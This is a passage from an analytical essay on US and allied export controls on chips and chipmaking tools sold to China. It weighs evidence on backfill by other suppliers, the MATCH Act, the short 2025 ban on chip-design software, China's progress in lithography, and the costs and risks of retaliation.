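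The rule also depends on foreign companies knowing who their customers are. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced nearly three million components for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo passed them to Huawei, which had been under a strict American ban since 2020, and Huawei used them in its AI processors. The House committee also describes smugglers who sent AI chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia.

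### Evidence of backfill

When one country stops selling, suppliers elsewhere can take the orders, which trade analysts call backfill. Bonnet and colleagues, economists at the European Commission's research centre, tested for it with monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024. The figures covered the United States, the European Union, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and 32 categories of goods, including 17 of chipmaking equipment and 13 of chips. They compared exports to China before and after four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023.

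To separate the effect of the controls from a worldwide boom in chips, the economists compared the change in controlled goods going to China with the change in the same goods going elsewhere, and with the change in uncontrolled chip-related goods going to China. The difference left after both comparisons is their estimate of the effect. The model measures proportional changes, so the coefficient of 0.508 for equipment from countries other than the United States means an increase of 66 percent (e^0.508 − 1), worth about $11.5 billion a year.

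The increase was 139 percent for the EU, 94 percent for Singapore and 65 percent for Japan. Taiwan's equipment exports to China fell by 38 percent, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with American chip companies. The effect was small at first and grew after about eight months. American chip exports to China fell by 22 percent in the preferred model, though that estimate is only weakly significant, and by 36 percent in another. American equipment exports showed no significant change.

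That last result makes the word "backfill" a little misleading, because if American toolmakers did not lose sales overall, European and Japanese companies were not simply replacing them. Chinese chipmakers were probably buying more equipment in total, partly because they expected the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose restrictions too, as Bonnet and colleagues also suggest. Chinese industrial policy may also have raised demand for the controlled categories especially, which would inflate the estimate. When the economists allowed for changes in Chinese demand across broader groups of products, the coefficient fell to 0.313, which was still statistically significant and implies an increase of about 37 percent.

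Customs data also do not distinguish the most advanced machines from ordinary ones in the same category, so the study can't show that China obtained the tools Washington most wanted to withhold. The data record where a shipment started, not who owns the factory. Barbe and Hunt report that Applied Materials does half its manufacturing in Singapore, so part of Singapore's increase may consist of American companies' machines. Still, the study is good evidence that American controls did not cut China's overall supply of chipmaking equipment in their first two years.

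### Why allies decide the outcome

Allied governments can close a supply completely, as they did with EUV machines. ASML is the only seller, the Dutch government agreed to block exports in 2019, and the block applies to every buyer in China. The House committee contrasts this with the rest of the production line, where it found that many known chokepoint tools "are only restricted for a subset of Chinese chipmakers" and that suppliers can ship them to anyone else in the country. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

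Restrictions on named buyers leave gaps. A new plant can buy equipment before governments agree that it is making advanced chips. Huali Microelectronics, for example, was reportedly preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai while it was neither on the Entity List nor under allied restrictions. Once a machine is in China, American inspectors need Chinese permission to check where it is, which can take weeks or months. Owners can also improve older machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers. The committee wants Congress to tighten the controls, so it has an interest in stressing the gaps, but the sales figures and the European study support its main point.

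Controls on shipments also miss chips that never enter China. As of April 2026, the committee found no restrictions on Chinese companies using advanced American chips through cloud services abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reportedly deploying about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. Closing this gap depends more on rules for cloud companies and on the countries that host the data centres than on allies that make chipmaking tools.

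CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a coordination problem in which no ally wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its total sales in 2026 (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). If the Netherlands stopped selling immersion machines and Japan did not, Nikon could take some of those orders, so China would lose less than ASML would.

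The MATCH Act, which members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American export restrictions, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend its jurisdiction to all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology. The bill would ban sales of chokepoint tools to all of China. It would also restrict servicing at plants belonging to SMIC, Huawei and other named firms, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026). The president could use a national security waiver to allow more time for negotiations.

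The bill had not become law by December 4, 2026. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, gave the last approval needed on December 3. Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026) reported that the MATCH Act could pass that month as part of the defence bill.

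The Dutch government was trying to stop the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. His trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that if the bill passed, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). These accounts come from Chinese state media, which have an obvious reason to play up a quarrel between allies, but they relay public statements and reports by Reuters and Bloomberg.

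The Dutch government mainly objects to Washington making the decision for it, and has already accepted strict limits on ASML. An agreed ban on immersion machines therefore seems possible, though it would probably be narrower and slower than Congress wants. A ban imposed by Washington could take effect sooner, because ASML would struggle to do without American technology at short notice, but it would also give ASML and its Japanese competitors their strongest reason yet to start replacing that technology.

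## Whether cutting off supply slows China or speeds substitution

When foreign companies stop selling a product to China, Chinese buyers lose something they need, but Chinese developers gain customers. Xia Gang, whom the newspaper interviewed in 2018, expected a short ban on EDA software to lead to piracy, and self-reliance to come only after decades. In 2025 the US government restricted sales of EDA software to China for a very short time.

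### The EDA ban of 2025

On May 23, 2025, the Commerce Department sent Cadence a letter requiring licences for sales to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). Synopsys received a similar letter on May 29. On July 2, 34 days later, Synopsys (2025) announced that the department had withdrawn the restrictions with immediate effect. The department also told Cadence and Siemens that it had withdrawn the restrictions.

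Washington lifted the ban under a trade deal in which both countries eased restrictions on critical technologies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China* described the move as an exchange for rare earths, a group of metals that China dominates. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, judged that the ban looked more like a negotiating tactic than a lasting policy, because keeping it in place would have been so disruptive.

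The episode is weak evidence for or against Xia's forecast. Designing an advanced chip takes far longer than 34 days, so no company had time to finish a project with Chinese tools and find out whether they worked. Designers who waited lost about a month, which fits his expectation, but they would probably have waited whether or not they could get pirated copies. The ban may have mattered more as a warning. Chinese customers learned that Washington could withdraw the software within days, then got it back with time to prepare for the next ban, which is a poor result for a government that wants to deny China a capability.

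Huawei comes closer to a test of a long embargo because it has been under a strict American ban since 2020. In November 2026 it presented a set of Chinese EDA programs that it had linked together and tested on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). He Qing, the chairman of Phlexing, which supplied two of the programs, called it the industry's first successful integration of domestic tools. One of Phlexing's programs calculates how a chip's wiring affects its signals, and the other checks that power reaches every part reliably. Phlexing had worked with Huawei for several years, so the project probably began before the 2025 ban.

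If the chain works as he described, Huawei reached a first working version in about six years, much sooner than Xia's "decades". But Huawei has far more money and engineers than most chip designers, and one test project doesn't show that its tools can handle the largest AI processors.

The rest of the industry has moved more slowly. In 2018 the newspaper blamed China's weakness in large digital circuits on its tools for automatic synthesis, layout and wiring. Eight years later Empyrean, China's leading EDA supplier, had largely the same weaknesses. It was still buying companies to fill gaps in verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation (Li, 2026, *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*). It planned to pay about $33 million for control of Easy-Logic, a specialist in logic optimisation (Li, 2026, *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA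 gaps*). Analysts quoted in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) thought that breaking American dominance would be difficult.

### Photolithography and the items around it

The case that cutting off supply slows China is strongest in EUV photolithography, where the Dutch have blocked sales since 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine but was years from production. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype of the light source alone, with an output of 15 watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the light source was still three to five years from mass production. If no other Chinese team reaches mass production sooner, China will have gone at least ten years without EUV machines that it could otherwise have bought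 from ASML.

China is further along with immersion machines. *The Information*, an American technology news outlet, reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company had begun making them and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), carried by The Straits Times. Two state-owned shareholders had set it up in August 2023 with seven billion yuan in registered capital, and it had absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and a start-up called Yuliangsheng. ASML's shares fell 8 percent on *The Information*'s report.

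A source told Reuters that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan said a handful of machines doesn't amount to high-volume manufacturing, which requires speed, reliability over thousands of wafer runs and precise alignment of each layer with the one below. It is also unclear whether customers have the machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that Aishengna had delivered the first five. But at the end of October, Chiu's *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* (2026) said only that Chinese chipmakers might receive one later in the year.

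Chiu counts 343 DUV machines that China relies on for advanced chipmaking. If Aishengna built 20 a year, it would need about 17 years to replace them, even if each did as much work as a foreign machine. It will presumably build more each year once the design works, but *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that ASML makes 130 a year. Chiu also argues that American and allied companies are speeding China's progress by continuing to service its foreign machines.

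A Chinese immersion machine would still need photoresist, and Chinese suppliers hold under 1 percent of the market for the type that immersion machines use, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Even if Aishengna's machine succeeded completely, Chinese plants would therefore still depend on Japan for photoresist.

China has done better in etching and deposition, although the United States and its allies have restricted exports of the most advanced tools since 2022 and 2023. James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in these fields. That makes them look a little stronger than they are, because KLA is mainly known for inspection equipment. Applied Materials or Lam Research would be a more demanding comparison.

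These histories cannot isolate the effect of export controls. Comparing photolithography with a listed item outside the chip controls, such as LiDAR, would not isolate it either, because the items started from very different positions. *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies* shows that in 2018 the Chinese company SureStar was already selling a 16-line LiDAR sensor for $4,500, close to the $4,000 that the American firm Velodyne charged. One Chinese expert thought that Chinese and American companies could start from the same point in solid-state LiDAR, which replaces the rotating mechanism with electronics, but nobody said anything similar about EUV machines.

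Governments also choose what to control partly because it is hard to replace, so one would expect slow progress afterwards even if the controls had no effect on Chinese research. And Beijing directs money to the sectors under the most pressure, which may speed up their progress. Whether a product is banned may therefore explain little about how quickly China replaces it. Japan required a licence for only the most advanced photoresist technology in 2024, for example, yet Chinese suppliers of immersion photoresist have barely entered the market.

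### Studies of Chinese firms

Economists can better estimate a rule's effect by comparing companies it affected with similar companies it didn't. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for a June 2007 American rule on exports that could help China's military. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but after a review the Commerce Department removed 18 and controlled the other 59.

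The economists compared Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with companies that had imported only the exempted products. They subtracted the second group's change after 2007 from the first group's, which removes the effect of anything that affected both equally, such as a national boom. They also allowed for differences between counties in each year, which would include the effects of local subsidies, and for companies' earlier growth and patenting.

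| Outcome at affected companies | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Value of controlled goods imported from the US | −89.5% |
| Value of controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Number of active inventors | +30.4% |

Other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost American goods. The companies responded by doing more research, with the increase concentrated among those not owned by the state. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products responded even more strongly, filing 361 percent more patent applications related to those products. But their chance of filing any such application rose by only 4.4 percentage points, so a fairly small number of suppliers probably account for most of the increase.

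This is good evidence that a cut-off can push companies into research they would not otherwise have done, but weaker evidence that they found substitutes. A patent application describes an invention and doesn't require a product that works reliably or that anyone wants to buy. In photolithography, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment was already obtaining more patents each year in 2018, but eight years later China's immersion machines still need testing. If the companies studied had replaced the missing goods with equally good domestic ones, the change would probably show in sales or product quality, which patent counts don't measure.

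The fall in imports seems to conflict with the European study of chip controls, which found that other countries exported more equipment to China. But the 2007 review had considered whether other countries sold each product, so the products that stayed under control were probably harder to find elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also followed only companies that were already importing before the rule, while the European study counted all exports to China, including those to newly built chip plants. National imports can grow even if the original buyers import less. Chinese chipmakers after 2020 also expected more restrictions and had reason to stockpile.

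*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses the 2012 to 2024 accounts of public and private Chinese firms to compare those on the U.S. Entity List with others, allowing for different listing dates. Revenue at firms on the Entity List fell by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent. Most of the effects on financial health persisted, but the study found no significant effect on solvency, so the average firm on the list became much smaller without being driven out of business.

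The data could not show whether listed firms had moved business to new companies with different names. If some did, the same owners may still be earning part of the lost revenue. A listed company's loss also doesn't measure China's loss, because an unlisted Chinese competitor might take its customers.

Albertson and colleagues also cite several papers finding that listing raises a firm's R&D intensity, usually defined as research spending divided by revenue. That measure can mislead because it also rises when revenue falls. If revenue falls by 58 percent and research spending stays the same, R&D intensity rises by 138 percent. The 49.1 percent increase in the study of the 2007 rule is more persuasive because it is an increase in research spending itself.

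### Whether the controls backfire

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published some of the main criticism of the chip controls. Its *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* accepts that the controls limit China's access to frontier technology in the short term. But it argues that public investment, government purchasing rules and fear of further cut-offs are moving Chinese buyers to domestic chips and equipment. In its view, this has made China's push for self-reliance more unified and urgent than it would otherwise have been.

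FDD replies that China's effort to build its own chip industry began long before the controls, with heavy state funding since 2014. The 2018 series supports this, since its interviewees were already asking for subsidies and government purchases. Lifting the controls would therefore not persuade Beijing to stop pursuing self-reliance.

FDD's reply is convincing about the government but less so about Chinese companies, many of which preferred foreign products until supply was cut off. In the study of the 2007 rule, affected companies increased their research by more than unaffected ones, even though national industrial policy applied to both groups. The study is limited, however, because the rule predates both the funding that began in 2014 and the much tighter controls on chips.

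FDD also argues that controls can be useful without being permanent or perfect, because they raise China's costs and give the United States time to expand allied supply and deploy its own AI faster. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report critical of the controls, Wessner (2026) agrees that they can delay China's progress but argues that they cannot secure lasting American leadership. He would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. The two positions are closer than the argument about backfiring suggests, since they disagree mainly about how much a delay is worth.

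A delay could matter a great deal in AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, as central to the debate over American controls. If this process speeds up research, a country that is a year ahead when it begins may pull further away. A control could then have served its purpose by the time China overcomes it. If improvements spread quickly between countries, a year's delay in chips would matter much less.

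A delay in making chips also needn't delay AI by as much, because Chinese developers can use licensed H200s, rented foreign data centres and SMIC's 7-nanometre chips. SMIC can make the 7-nanometre chips on older machines by exposing the same layer several times, a technique called multiple patterning. To slow the training of Chinese models, controls have to reduce the total computing power that Chinese developers can use, wherever it is. The ten years that China may go without EUV machines are therefore an upper limit on the delay in AI, which will probably be shorter.

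### The Cold War comparison

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic goods to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The US government has tried to build a smaller version for chips, with what President Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan called a "high fence around a small yard". Many officials and observers were optimistic about it, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) is more pessimistic.

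There are good reasons to think that controls on China are harder to enforce than CoCom's were. CoCom controlled types of goods going to whole countries. Washington now relies heavily on lists of named companies, and Albertson and colleagues count more than 1,300 Chinese firms added to the Entity List since 2013. A listed company can try to get around the controls by setting up an unlisted affiliate, which would not work against controls on a whole country. China is also far more integrated into the world economy than the Soviet Union was. Its companies are important customers for the firms that have to enforce the controls, and it can withhold goods that those firms need.

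### Costs and retaliation

Cutting off supply also hurts American companies. A New York Fed study by Crosignani and colleagues, summarised by Albertson and colleagues, found that when the US government restricted exports to a Chinese company, that company's American suppliers stopped exporting to Chinese companies altogether. The suppliers' market value, profitability and employment fell. The Chinese customers found new suppliers in China and other countries to offset the loss of American ones.

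The suppliers gave up more trade than the law required, probably because they could not be sure who else was off limits. Liu and colleagues describe the same caution after 2007, when smaller exporters struggled to trace Chinese companies' links to the military and avoided any deal that risked penalties. A narrow control can therefore reduce trade by much more than the sales it forbids.

Slow licensing also costs American firms sales. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) reports that in a 2026 survey by the U.S.-China Business Council, 82 percent of the firms with delayed licences said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The council's members have an interest in saying this because they want to sell to China, and the alternative products might be inferior. Investors did value the Chinese market for EDA software. Bloomberg Law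 reported that shares in Synopsys and Cadence each rose by as much as 6 percent the day after the ban ended.

China can retaliate with its own chokepoints. The 2025 deal is the clearest example, because Washington lifted its ban on chip design (EDA) software, which China could not easily replace, and obtained rare earths in return. The ban could count as a success if it was meant as a bargaining chip. If it was meant to slow Chinese chip design, it failed, because China used its hold over rare earths to get it lifted after 34 days. The possibility of retaliation therefore affects how long a control lasts as well as how much it hurts the country imposing it, and a control that lasts only weeks produces none of the delay that FDD has in mind.

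The list of 63 technology sectors that Chinese researchers have drawn up for possible sanctions suggests that Beijing could apply such pressure more widely. But China would face the same problem as the United States. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alfaro and others, which found that China's 2010 cuts to its rare-earth export quotas led to new sources of supply and more innovation worldwide in the industries that use rare earths. Yet 15 years later, China controlled enough of the rare-earth supply to trade rare earths for chip-design software.
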